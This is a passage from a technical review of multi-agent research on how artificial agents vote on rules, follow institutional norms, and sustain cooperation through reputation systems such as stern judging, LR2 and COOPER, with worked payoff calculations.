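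A delayed law may take effect too late or never. Groups passed 66 delayed expulsion laws across all versions of the game, but only 24 were in runs that later expelled anyone. Delay could also help an agent pass a harmful rule by postponing its effects.

Rehm also tried three changes on the poorest lake. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every successful group had reduced its membership. Starting with 100 units in the treasury also raised the share to 27.5%, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by passing laws to share out the reserve. Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised it only to 15.0%. That agent passed every expulsion law it proposed, so the majority vote was not the only obstacle. But these groups passed slightly fewer laws than groups that voted,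 so the effect of removing the vote is hard to isolate.

The votes depended heavily on the instructions. In a separate test with a lake too poor to support five agents, agents approved their own expulsion 34% of the time. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also promised a reward through the group's survival, so it changed the agents' incentives as well as their attitude. Results like these are weak evidence of how an agent would vote after learning from its own rewards.

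### Rules that come from outside

Agents can benefit from a rule without writing it. *Altared Environments*, a preliminary paper, studies 16 agents trained by reinforcement learning in a game of planting and eating berries. Berries of all colours ripen faster when one colour dominates the field, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Planting brings no reward, so each agent also has an incentive to leave it to the others. Agents can zap one another, which reduces the target's reward by 10.

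The designers decide that everyone should plant red. An agent gains 10 for zapping someone who has not planted red and loses 10 for zapping someone who has. In one version, agents can discover the rule only through their rewards. In another, a patch in the middle of the map, called the altar, displays the approved colour, and an agent that steps on it keeps the colour in memory. A third version has no rule, and zapping does not change the zapper's reward.

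Agents with the altar earned the most from berries, minus penalties for being zapped, followed by those with the hidden rule and then those without a rule. Both groups with a rule filled more than 95% of the field with red berries, but more agents in the hidden-rule group still planted other colours or nothing. Agents with the altar punished offenders increasingly often as training went on, while agents with the hidden rule largely stopped.

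The designers reward enforcement here, which removes the second dilemma from the public-goods example. The experiment is also weak evidence that agents consulted the altar, because the altar always showed red in these runs. An agent could learn to punish everyone who had not planted red without looking at it. A better test would change the altar's colour between episodes and check whether the punishments changed too.

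In *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024), a language-model agent joins a group of programmed fruit pickers in a place where one or more institutions announce which behaviour is acceptable. The agent has to work out from how the pickers behave which institution, if any, they follow. An agent with a component for tracking this found the right institution faster than one without it, and was better at ignoring an institution that nobody obeyed. A newcomer needs this ability wherever written rules and actual practice differ.

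People can also vote on rules that a machine has designed. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues had groups of four people play a public-goods game with unequal starting amounts. Equal sharing can leave a richer player worse off in such a game. If one of the five agents in the earlier example starts with 40 units and the others with 10, and all of them contribute everything, each gets back 32. The rich agent loses 8 and would vote against equal sharing. Koster and colleagues used simulated players modelled on human data to train a neural network to divide the pot in the way that would win the most votes. Real players then tried the network's scheme and a conventional one, and voted for one of them.

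The network's scheme won a majority against the conventional alternatives. It reduced the initial inequality and returned little to players who contributed only a small share of what they had. The players could choose between two schemes but not propose or amend one, and the researchers' software carried out the division. Training a scheme to win votes is also risky, because it could win by favouring three players at the expense of the fourth.

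### Could learning agents vote in their own rules?

None of the experiments discussed here shows agents trained by reinforcement learning choosing their own rules by vote. The voters were prompted language models in Project Sid and in the experiments by Rehm and by Faulkner and colleagues, and people in Democratic AI. The agents in *Altared Environments* learned by reinforcement learning but had no vote. The voters studied by Airiau, Grandi and Perotto did learn, but they chose among fixed candidates, not rules that would govern their own later behaviour. Faulkner and colleagues suggest multi-agent reinforcement learning as a next step for their system.

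The public-goods example shows why this could be difficult. Suppose five learners have settled on contributing nothing when a fine of 0.7 per unit withheld comes into force. At first, each pays 7 and keeps 3, compared with 10 before. If all contribute the same amount g, each earns 3 + 1.7g, so they are better off than before the fine only once each contributes more than about 4.1 units. Learners that voted on recent experience would repeal the fine before then, even though it would eventually have doubled their rewards.

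A vote also gives a learner little feedback. With five voters, one agent's ballot changes the result only when the other four split evenly. This happens 37.5% of the time if they vote at random, and almost never once they agree. An agent in a united group earns the same reward however it votes, so its votes can drift. If several agents' votes drift at once, the group could lose a good rule that none of them had reason to oppose.

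Before holding a vote, designers could let agents learn under each rule long enough to see its full effect, much as Koster and colleagues let people play under both schemes. The agents would then compare 20 with 10 instead of 3 with 10. This takes far more training, and someone other than the voters has to keep the fine in force during the trial.

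## Reputation under a fixed judging rule

Someone has to collect a fine, which takes effort. Agents that keep track of one another's conduct can punish with less effort, by refusing to help an agent with a bad record. In the donation game with cost c = 1 and benefit b = 5, refusing even saves the punisher 1.

Strangers can also reward an agent for helping others by helping it in turn. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced this mechanism, indirect reciprocity, to evolutionary theory in 1998. It suits large populations in which the same two agents rarely meet again.

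Indirect reciprocity requires a judging rule, often called a social norm, which turns an observed act into a new reputation. In the simplest case, a designer fixes the rule, a central judge applies it to every act, and all agents can look up the result. The agents then have to learn only how to act on reputations. Later experiments let them learn how to judge as well.

### Four-bit judging rules

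Most experiments allow two reputations, good and bad, and two acts, helping and refusing. The judge considers what the agent did and what reputation its partner had. This gives four cases, and the rule assigns a 1 (good) or a 0 (bad) to each, so there are 16 possible rules. Researchers write each rule as four bits. Stern judging, for example, is 1001.

| Judging rule | Refuses a bad partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Helps a good partner |
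|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four rules judge actions toward good partners the same way and differ only in how they judge actions toward bad ones. Image scoring ignores the partner's reputation, so it cannot distinguish an agent that punishes a defector from one that exploits a cooperator, as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. Under simple standing, an agent gets a bad reputation only for refusing to help a good partner. Under stern judging, it also gets one for helping a bad partner. Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does.

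These differences matter a great deal once agents make mistakes. Suppose every agent tries to help good partners and refuse bad ones, 1% of attempts to help fail, and the judge gets 1% of reputations wrong. Let g be the share of agents with a good reputation. An agent that meets a good partner comes away with a good reputation about 98% of the time. After meeting a bad partner, the figure is 99% under stern judging or simple standing, but 1% under image scoring or shunning. The share of good agents therefore settles where

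$$g = 0.98\,g + 0.99\,(1-g) \quad\text{or}\quad g = 0.98\,g + 0.01\,(1-g)$$

The solutions are 98% and about 33%. Under image scoring, one mistake gives an agent a bad reputation, the next agent to refuse it gets one too, and this continues until two thirds of a population of well-meaning agents have bad reputations.

### When a good reputation pays

Suppose the judge uses stern judging, all other agents help only agents with good reputations, and both agents in a meeting choose whether to help, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner responds to the reputation an agent brought to the meeting, so the agent's act today affects only how it is treated at its next meeting.

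If today's partner is good, refusing saves c now. It also gives the agent a bad reputation, so the next partner withholds b. With a discount factor γ, helping is the better choice if

$$\gamma b > c$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, the agent needs a discount factor above 0.2. If today's partner is bad, the agent faces no trade-off, because refusing saves c and also earns a good reputation. An agent that has lost its good reputation can regain it in a single meeting, because only the latest act counts under the rule.

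The threshold of 0.2 is slightly lower than the 0.25 at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium between two agents that always meet each other. Geng and colleagues derived the condition γ > c/b for Q-learners that see both their own and their partner's reputation and rarely explore. They found that it holds for the "leading eight", a family of rules and matching strategies that includes simple standing and stern judging. Some members also consider the agent's own earlier reputation.

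Agents can have enough reason to help even when their reputations are not always visible. In a version with image scoring, where agents see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume it is good, the condition for helping becomes γqb > c. An agent with γ = 0.9 then has enough reason to help if partners see its reputation in more than 22% of meetings.

That version works only because Geng and colleagues made the agents refuse every bad partner. Under image scoring, an agent that is free to choose gives up c when it helps any partner, good or bad, and gains b at its next meeting. If it is patient enough to help good partners, it does even better by helping everyone. But once all agents help everyone, a bad reputation has no consequences, and agents again do better by defecting.

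Universal defection is still an equilibrium even under the best judging rule. If nobody helps anybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, and an agent that helps just loses c. Like repetition between fixed partners, reputation turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something close to a Stag Hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one.

Helping only good partners benefits an agent once enough others do the same. Suppose a share x of agents help only the good, and the rest never help. A good reputation is then worth xb at the next meeting, so an agent gains by helping a good partner if γxb > c. With b = 5, c = 1 and very patient agents (γ close to 1), x has to exceed about a fifth. Below that, each agent does best by defecting, which keeps x low.

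### Ten learners that mostly defected

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether independent learners would find the good equilibrium. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs and played the Prisoner's Dilemma under a central judge that used stern judging. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters. The judge made one mistake in a thousand. The agents explored 10% of the time and had a discount factor of 0.99, far above the 0.2 that theory requires when the benefit is five times the cost.

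The learning agents still mostly defected. Averaged over 20 runs, cooperation reached only about 40% even when the benefit was ten times the cost. When the benefit was five times the cost, stern judging did barely better than a rule that labels everyone bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well instead of learning from their own rewards, predict 70% to 75% cooperation for ten agents at that ratio.

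Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the failure to the bad equilibrium. The learners do not account for changes in one another's strategies, and early in training they behave so erratically that their reputations carry little information about them.

Two remedies helped at a ratio of five. One was to replace some learners with fixed agents that always help the good and refuse the bad. Cooperation jumped once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes. This is close to what the threshold for x predicts. With two fixed agents among ten, a learner meets one of them in two of every nine encounters, so a good reputation is worth about 0.99 × 2/9 × 5 = 1.1, slightly more than the cost of helping. With only one fixed agent, it is worth about 0.55, which is less than the cost.

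The learners adopted the same strategy as the fixed agents instead of helping everyone, because under stern judging an agent that helps a bad partner loses its good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) goes further by making all of a learner's opponents fixed agents that follow simple standing or stern judging. The learner came to discriminate sharply between good and bad partners, but its task was much easier because there were no other learners to lead it into universal defection.

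The other remedy, which Anastassacos and colleagues call introspection, changes the rewards. Each agent receives a mixture of its actual reward and what its policy would have earned against a copy of itself. An agent that defects against its copy gets 0, and one that cooperates with it gets 4, so the mixture favours cooperation whatever the others do. Cooperation rose to 75% at most. It fell back to about half when the payoff against the copy made up nearly all of the mixture, because the actual rewards then had too little influence.

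Introspection gives agents a motive to cooperate but doesn't settle what the labels mean. Under stern judging, agents could just as well help only "bad" partners and refuse "good" ones. Helping a bad partner earns a bad label, and so does refusing a good one, so everyone soon carries the bad label and everyone gets help. Either reading of the labels works if all agents share it. In the introspection runs, the population was sometimes split between the two readings, and agents refused partners that were trying to cooperate.

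Fixed agents and introspection work well together because the fixed agents settle the meaning of the labels. With introspection, cooperation reached at least 90% when only 5% of agents were fixed. Anyone can add a few well-behaved programs to a system, but introspection requires changing the other agents' rewards. Only someone who controls their training can do that, and if the agents have separate owners, those owners may not allow it.

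Anastassacos and colleagues also removed the central judge. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged the two players, and agents had to learn how to judge without being rewarded for it. Cooperation did not emerge without help. Fixing the strategies of half the agents produced only 30% cooperation, and adding introspection raised this to 80%. With both, the agents settled on image scoring in three quarters of cases. According to the incentive argument, image scoring gives a patient agent no reason to refuse bad partners, so cooperation may have depended on the many fixed agents that kept refusing them.

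### Five hundred learners that cooperated

Later learners have done much better without fixed agents or altered rewards. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners that also met at random and played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma under a central judge. The population reached cooperation under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into defection under image scoring, shunning and a rule that labels everyone bad.

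In the successful runs, strategies that discriminate between good and bad partners first competed with plain defection. Once enough agents discriminated, the rest of the population quickly followed. Stern judging needed fewer discriminators than simple standing to reach this tipping point.

The difference from the ten learners is likely due in part to what the agents could see. When a Q-learner helps, this subtracts 1 from its immediate reward, which also includes whatever its current partner gives it based on the reputation it already had. The benefit of 5 that helping now will bring later can affect its estimate of the value of helping only through the value of the next state.

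Suppose all other agents discriminate. If an agent can see its own reputation, a state in which that reputation is good is worth 5 more than one in which it is bad, because the next partner will help. The agent therefore values helping a good partner 5γ − 1 more than refusing. If the agent sees only its partner's reputation, its next state shows whether the next partner is good, which in a large population does not depend on what the agent just did. Helping then gets no credit for future benefits, so the agent values it exactly 1 less than refusing at any discount factor.

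Chiva Gil's agents see both their own reputation and their opponent's. Anastassacos and colleagues are less clear about what their agents see. Their notation for strategies includes both reputations, but their description of the Q-learners gives the opponent's reputation as the state. If the agents saw nothing else, a discount factor of 0.99 would not have helped, because the learning rule could not connect a good deed with its reward.

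Yet making 20% of the agents fixed did lead these learners to cooperate, which we would not expect from the argument about credit alone. A loop that Geng and colleagues found in one-shot games may explain it. An agent that mostly helps has a good reputation and earns well. Its occasional defections earn even more, so it eventually switches to defecting. Its earnings then fall, and it quickly lowers its estimate of what defecting earns because it is defecting nearly all the time. Its estimate for helping is still high because it now rarely updates it, so it switches back.

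In Geng and colleagues' one-shot game, two identical learners can stay in this loop if they explore less than 1 − √(c/b) of the time, which is 55% when b = 5 and c = 1. They cooperate most of the time, although defection would always yield a higher payoff. Geng and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration rather than a real incentive to cooperate, and it disappears when agents explore more.

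Chiva Gil compared several versions of the learning algorithm under stern judging, with benefits from two to eight times the cost. Populations reached the tipping point more easily when updates were more random, and when an agent's learning rate for an action depended on how often it had taken that action in that situation.

Randomness helps because several agents have to start discriminating at about the same time, and random swings in their estimates can cause this. Geng and colleagues calculated that the swings shrink as an agent averages more experiences into each update, with a batch 100 times as large making them a tenth as big. In their simulations, where agents saw both reputations, populations that began with universal defection could reach each of the leading eight strategies.

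It is still unknown how much of the improvement comes from visible reputations and how much from the algorithm. Chiva Gil names both as crucial, but the published comparison covers only algorithms, and the two populations also differ in size. Training the ten original learners twice, once with their own reputations visible to them and once without, would answer most of this question.

Agents can also use a record to choose whom they meet. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) let 30 Q-learners pick their partners, knowing only the last action they had seen each one take, which is the same kind of information that image scoring uses. One randomly chosen bystander watched each game. In the end, more than 90% of games were mutually cooperative, whereas agents that could rely only on their own experience mostly exploited one another. Choosing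 partners changes the incentive, because a defector loses partners as well as their help. Leung and colleagues contrast this with random matching, under which earlier learners with similar information ended in mutual defection.

### Cooperation that leaves a group out

Many platforms show a person's ratings beside their name and photograph, so others can discriminate by group as well as by record. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into a majority with 90% of the agents and an otherwise identical minority with 10%. The judge could apply one four-bit rule to meetings within a group and another to meetings between groups, giving 256 possible combinations. Agents could also treat members of their own group differently from outsiders.

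Smit and Santos measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group, so 1 means equal payoffs. The measure depends on the stakes as well as on how agents behave. Suppose majority members receive help in 90% of meetings and minority members in 80%, while both give help in 89%. Fairness is 0.86 when b = 5 but 0.47 when b = 1.25, because the same gap in help received is then much larger relative to what either group earns.

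They first checked all 65,536 combinations of a judging rule and a strategy for each group, looking for those in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy. If the majority always defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation among its own members, but a defecting minority did not stop the majority from cooperating. The threshold for x explains why. A minority agent meets another member of its group in only a tenth of its encounters, so a good reputation within the group is worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the 1 it gives up by helping.

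Judging rules that ignored groups produced fair outcomes, though not always cooperative ones. Some biased rules supported a population in which majority agents helped only one another and the minority always defected. But some biased rules could still lead to equal treatment, because agents that ignored groups were also in equilibrium under them. The most cooperative and fair outcomes came from rules that used simple standing or stern judging, in any combination, within and between groups. Image scoring within groups destroyed cooperation, but using it only between groups did little harm if simple standing or stern judging applied within them.

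For each rule, Smit and Santos then trained 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, in 50 runs of 250,000 interactions. The learners played the one-sided donation game without seeing their own reputations. Whenever an agent received help or was refused it, the update credited the result to that agent's most recent action as a donor. This update gives learners the link between action and reward that Chiva Gil's agents have to find through their own reputations.

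When benefits were ten times the cost, applying stern judging to everyone produced nearly as much cooperation and fairness as the theory predicted. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had reached only about 40% cooperation under the same rule and ratio. Other rules that looked just as good in theory did worse. When the judge used stern judging within groups and simple standing between them, the runs split about equally among three patterns with different levels of cooperation. Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need strict rules.

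When the benefit was smaller, strictness alone did not ensure cooperation. The outcome then depended heavily on how many learners started out helping agents with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones, regardless of group.

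## Agents that learn how to judge one another

Without a central judge, as in one of Anastassacos and colleagues' tests, agents have to work out for themselves which acts deserve a good reputation, and the game's rewards provide little guidance. Rating a partner doesn't immediately change an agent's own reward. The rating can benefit the agent only later, if it changes how others treat the partner, the partner then behaves differently, and the agent meets that partner again. With ten agents in random pairs, an agent meets a particular partner in only one in nine encounters on average.

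A rating is also useless unless other agents interpret it the same way. Suppose half of a group helps partners rated 1 and the other half helps partners rated 0. An agent then gets help half the time whatever its rating, so it has no reason to prefer one rating to the other. Lewis's sender and receiver had a similar problem, but they were rewarded as soon as they found a shared code.

Some researchers have built part of the solution into the agents' rewards, while others have tried to train the ratings from the game's rewards alone.

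### A motive to keep up with the group

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave agents a reason to care how their contributions compared with those of others. Groups of five played Cleanup, the game with the orchard and the polluted river. Each agent learned from the reward

$$r = r_{\text{game}} - \alpha\,\max(\bar c - c,\,0) - \beta\,\max(c-\bar c,\,0)$$

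where c is the amount the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. With α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, an agent loses about 15 times as much for falling one unit behind the average as for getting one unit ahead. The large penalty represents a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the small one a dislike of being exploited.

McKee and colleagues compared 120 trained agents with 120 people, who received no such artificial reward. In one condition, players could tell one another apart and see what each had contributed. In the other, players looked largely alike and could not fully track contributions. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable.

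This increase is unsurprising for the agents, because the added motive works only if contributions are visible. Identifiable agents also took turns at the river more and kept to separate stretches of it less, which is more interesting because the formula doesn't specify who should clean where or when. People showed the same pattern, and groups that took turns more also earned more.

But people may have cooperated for other reasons. Players who recognise one another can more easily see whose turn it is to clean, and they can aim fines at those who never do (a player could give up 4 points to take 40 from another). Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported the experiment again in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They did not claim that reputation explains the human results, and they accepted that other models might also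 fit those results.

McKee and colleagues' agents did not have to learn what to approve of, because the formula counts more cleaning as better. The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learn this from punishments. Each agent sees every punishment in the group and trains a classifier on this record to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved. It also has a built-in motive to punish as the group does. Apart from sharing the public record, the agents learn separately.

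Shared norms emerged among these agents. The motive to agree gives them a reason to judge alike, whether or not the norm is useful. A group that began by punishing its cleaners would have the same reason to continue. In *Altared Environments*, the designers avoided this risk by choosing the rule themselves. Vinitsky and colleagues instead studied the conditions under which emergent norms were beneficial.

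### Rewards scaled by reputation

In Learning with Reputation Reward, or LR2, agents learn the ratings themselves, and the ratings change what other agents learn from. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a reputation P between 0 and 1, which is a running average of its neighbours' ratings. The agent then learns from

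$$r = [\,\beta + (1-\beta)P\,]\; r_{\text{game}}$$

With β = 0.5, an agent with a perfect reputation learns from its full reward, and one with the worst reputation learns from half of it. The table applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 and 1, assuming that cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors a reputation of 0.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
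| Agent cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2.5 | 0 |

The scaling has turned the game into a Stag Hunt. Greed is no longer a reason to defect, because an agent whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and only 2.5 by defecting, but fear that the partner will defect still is.

To train the ratings, LR2 looks at how they affect the neighbours' learning. After the agents have played and rated one another, each updates its policy using its scaled reward. They then play again, and each agent i compares what it earns from neighbour j with what it earns on average from its n neighbours:

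$$e_{ij} = r_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} r_{ik}$$

If an agent gains 1 from each of three neighbours and loses 0.3 from the fourth, its average gain per neighbour is 0.675. The fourth neighbour is 0.975 below that average, and the agent changes its ratings in the direction that would have led its neighbours to treat it better. (The published formula adds these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the training presumably uses them one neighbour at a time.) An agent also receives a penalty when its ratings differ from those that others give the same neighbour. Cooperation was highest when this penalty had a small weight.

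Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection earned 0. If only one agent defected, the defector received T = 1.3 and the cooperator S = −0.3. With these rewards, LR2 agents cooperated 98% of the time. Agents that could see reputations but learned from unscaled rewards never cooperated, although they reached 95% cooperation in a milder game.

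Learning the ratings may have mattered less than scaling the rewards. In further tests with T = 1.3 and β = 0.6, LR2 reached 82% cooperation and fixed image scoring reached 80%. With T = 1.37, cooperation fell to 15% under LR2 and 11% under image scoring, but was 37% under simple standing. Ren and colleagues do not say whether they also scaled the rewards under the fixed rules. They probably did, since visible reputations alone had failed in a similar game. If so, a simple rule that rewards cooperation did nearly as well as one learned by a second neural network.

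The scaling also has to be imposed on the agents. An LR2 agent with a bad reputation still receives its full payoff from the game, and the scaling reduces only the reward it learns from. An owner who wanted the largest payoff would have a reason to switch the scaling off. When a tenth of the agents ignored reputation, cooperation fell from 82% to 35%, and it disappeared when three tenths did. The method also requires calculating how a rating will change a neighbour's policy, which agents with separate owners would not normally know.

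Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation to decide how much agents care about one another. Their 10,000 Q-learners also play with four neighbours on a grid, under a fixed rule that raises an agent's reputation when it cooperates and lowers it when it defects. The neighbours' average reputation R̄, between 0 and 1, sets the weight that an agent gives to their payoffs:

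$$F = (1-\bar R)\,\Pi_{\text{own}} + \bar R\,\Pi_{\text{neighbours}}$$

An agent among neighbours with perfect reputations therefore ignores its own payoff entirely. If cooperating costs b, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it becomes the better choice when

$$\bar R > \frac{4b}{1+5b}$$

At b = 0.42 the threshold is 0.54, so if cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, at least three of the four neighbours must be cooperators. This requirement makes cooperation either spread widely or collapse. Populations could reach full cooperation up to about b = 0.42. At b = 0.47, some runs reached about 80% cooperation and others fell to zero, depending on whether a large enough cluster of cooperators survived the early stages. Reputation acts as an incentive here because the formula changes the reward that agents learn from, although Zhao and colleagues present it as information rather than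 an incentive.

### Ratings trained by the game's own rewards

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes COOPER (short for Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), which does not change the agents' rewards. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. Before each game, a gossip module ψ combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours in a social network, and the policy π uses the resulting scores to choose an action. After the game, an interaction module φ revises the agent's score for its partner, using what both did in their last two encounters.

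All three parts learn together by minimising

$$L = -\sum_t \hat A_t\,\log \pi\big(a_t \mid o_t,\ \phi(\psi(\xi_t,\ \xi_t^{\text{neighbours}}),\ h_t)\big)$$

Here a is the action, o is what the agent observes of the game, ξ is the scores, and h is the recent history with the partner. Â measures how much better the outcome was than the agent expected, so training makes successful actions more likely. The policy's choice depends on scores that φ and ψ produced, so the training signal passes back through the policy and adjusts φ and ψ too. Unlike in DIAL, this signal never passes into another agent's network.

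Song and colleagues tested groups of ten agents that met in random pairs for 50 steps. A network determined which agents shared scores, but not who played whom. It was either fully connected, small-world (mostly local ties with a few shortcuts) or scale-free (a few hubs with many ties). In the donation game, an agent that cooperated lost 0.3 and its partner gained 0.5. In the Coin Game, an agent gained 1 for each coin it took and lost 2 whenever the other agent took a coin of its colour.

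They first placed one COOPER agent among nine programmed agents that raised a partner's score by 0.25 for cooperating and lowered it by 0.25 for defecting. In one test, the nine helped only partners with a score above 0.5, so without the COOPER agent they would have defected forever. It learned to keep helping until its score passed the threshold. When it occupied a hub, its cooperation led the others to cooperate as well. An agent trained this way can evidently learn to use an existing reputation system.

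When all ten agents learned from scratch, they cooperated in 73% of their choices in the donation game on the scale-free network. Cooperation was lower on the small-world network and lowest on the fully connected one. Standard learners without the two modules ended up defecting. The improvement in the Coin Game was modest.

Cooperation in the donation game dropped markedly without the gossip module, because each agent could judge others only from its own encounters. When the interaction module was removed instead, cooperation never emerged, because the agents shared scores they had not linked to any behaviour.

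The result depended on the starting scores. Cooperation on the scale-free network fell from 73% to 56% when every score started at −1, to 48% when scores started at random, and to 38% when every score started at 1. It also fell to 40% with 30 agents and to 34% with 60 after the same number of training steps. Song and colleagues attributed this to opinions taking longer to spread.

### A score that follows the judge's own act

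COOPER agents invented a strange judging rule. In fully connected groups, they tended to defect against a partner if they had cooperated with it the last time, and to cooperate if they had defected. Song and colleagues explain the pattern with two agents, A and B. A cooperates if its score for B is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. A's score for B falls by about 1 each time A cooperates and rises by about 1 each time A defects. B treats A the same way.

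When both scores are 0, both agents cooperate and their scores drop to −1. Both then defect and their scores return to 0. Repeating this cycle earns them 0.2 in one step and nothing in the next, an average of 0.1 per step, while constant cooperation would earn them 0.2 per step.

A's score for B depends only on what A did, so B would have the same score if it had done the opposite. The score is in effect A's memory of its own last move, not a reputation in the ordinary sense, which would record what B has done.

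Song and colleagues argue that the pattern is an equilibrium because B gains nothing by defecting in the first step. B would get 0.5 for defecting, then lose 0.3 when it cooperates while A defects. The total is 0.2, the same as B would earn by following the pattern. But with their discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts for slightly less, so B gains a little by defecting. They also consider only a single departure from the pattern. If B always defects, A still cooperates in every second step, because A's score for B does not depend on B's behaviour. B then gains an average of 0.25 a step, and A loses an average of 0.15.

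The way COOPER trains its scores may be partly responsible. In play, the policy receives the partner's score from before the encounter, but in training it receives the revised score, which φ computes from a history that includes the action just taken. Training therefore lets the interaction module encode the agent's own action in the partner's score.

The two-agent example leaves out gossip, and not all COOPER agents followed its pattern. On the scale-free network, agents with few ties cooperated only some of the time after mutual cooperation, and always otherwise. Strict alternation would give 50% cooperation, well below the 73% these groups reached. Removing gossip lowered cooperation, so the shared scores must have been of some use. But if agents raise a partner's score when they refuse to help it, they mainly learn from gossip who has recently gone without help. Such a system could distribute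 help fairly, but it gives agents no reason to be helpful.

### Does a good name make exploitation worse?

Song and colleagues criticise LR2 for discouraging the agents it should encourage. Suppose a cooperator gives up 0.3 and its partner gives nothing back. With β = 0.5, LR2 reduces this loss to 0.15 if the cooperator's reputation is 0 but leaves it at 0.3 if its reputation is 1, so an exploited cooperator loses more reward when its reputation is better.

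The arithmetic is right, but the scaling never makes the loss larger than it is in the game. An agent with a perfect reputation learns from the true loss of 0.3, as it would without LR2. The same scaling applies to gains, so the effect of a good reputation depends on how many partners cooperate. In the game with T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and −0.3 from each defecting one. If a share x of its neighbours cooperate, it earns 1.3x − 0.3 on average. When x is above 0.23, this average is positive and a good reputation makes cooperation look better, but the criticism holds when x is below 0.23.

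For cooperation to spread, it must also look better than defecting with a bad name, which averages 1.3βx. A cooperator with a perfect reputation does better when

$$x > \frac{0.3}{1.3\,(1-\beta)}$$

The threshold rises from 0.46 at β = 0.5 to 0.58 at β = 0.6 and 0.77 at β = 0.7. In Ren and colleagues' tests with T = 1.3, which started with about half the agents cooperating, final cooperation fell from 98% to 82% to 15% across the same values. Cooperation was probably still high at β = 0.6, despite a threshold above one half, because cooperators formed clusters on the grid, which the calculation leaves out. LR2's main weakness in these tests was that its scaling was too mild to offset the temptation to defect.

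LR2 may also have done poorly in Song and colleagues' comparison because their version appears to use COOPER's reputation scale, which runs from −1 to 1, instead of LR2's original scale of 0 to 1. As they describe it, an agent with a reputation of −1 and β = 0.5 has all its rewards multiplied by zero, so it can learn nothing from them. The original method multiplies rewards by at least β. Because LR2 struggled in harsher games, Song and colleagues compared the methods in a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, which gives T = 1.25 and S = −0.25 when payoffs are divided by the 0.4 earned from mutual cooperation. Ren and colleagues, however, had reported that LR2 reached 98% cooperation on a grid in a slightly harder game, and 99% among randomly paired agents even at T = 1.37.

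COOPER's result is still an achievement because its usual donation game, with c = 0.3, corresponds to T = 2.5 and S = −1.5, which is harsher than any game Ren and colleagues tried.

### Tracing a rating back to the judge

*The Reciprocity Gradient* attacks the delay between a rating and its reward directly. Ordinary learners find out by trial and error whether an action paid off, which is difficult when the effect has passed through several other agents. This method calculates the effect instead. In its donation game, a donor gives an amount a between 0 and 1, and the recipient responds with a rating σ. The rating changes the donor's reputation s, which influences the amount a′ that a later partner gives the donor. Along this single path, the return on giving slightly more is

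$$-c + b\cdot\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma}\cdot\frac{\partial a'}{\partial s}$$

Suppose each extra unit given raises the rating by 1, each unit of rating raises the reputation by 0.5, and each unit of reputation raises the next gift by 0.8. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that gives one more unit gains 5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2 and loses 1, so giving more is worthwhile. The full method adds up all such paths, including those that run through the reputations of third parties.

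The learner cannot inspect the other agents, so it uses its own encounters with them to train models that predict how much each will give and how it will rate others. It then replays the meetings with these models in place of the agents and differentiates its total reward through the whole sequence. The same calculation trains the learner's ratings. A rating does not directly affect the learner's reward, but it can change the rated agent's reputation and, through that, how much the agent later gives.

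In the main test, some of the learner's partners always refused to help. Others gave more when their own reputation and their partner's were high, so the learner benefited from rating them well. It learned to do this and earned 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Competing methods, including LR2, ended up giving almost nothing to anyone. LR2 was at a disadvantage because its ratings work by changing what neighbours learn, and these partners did not learn.

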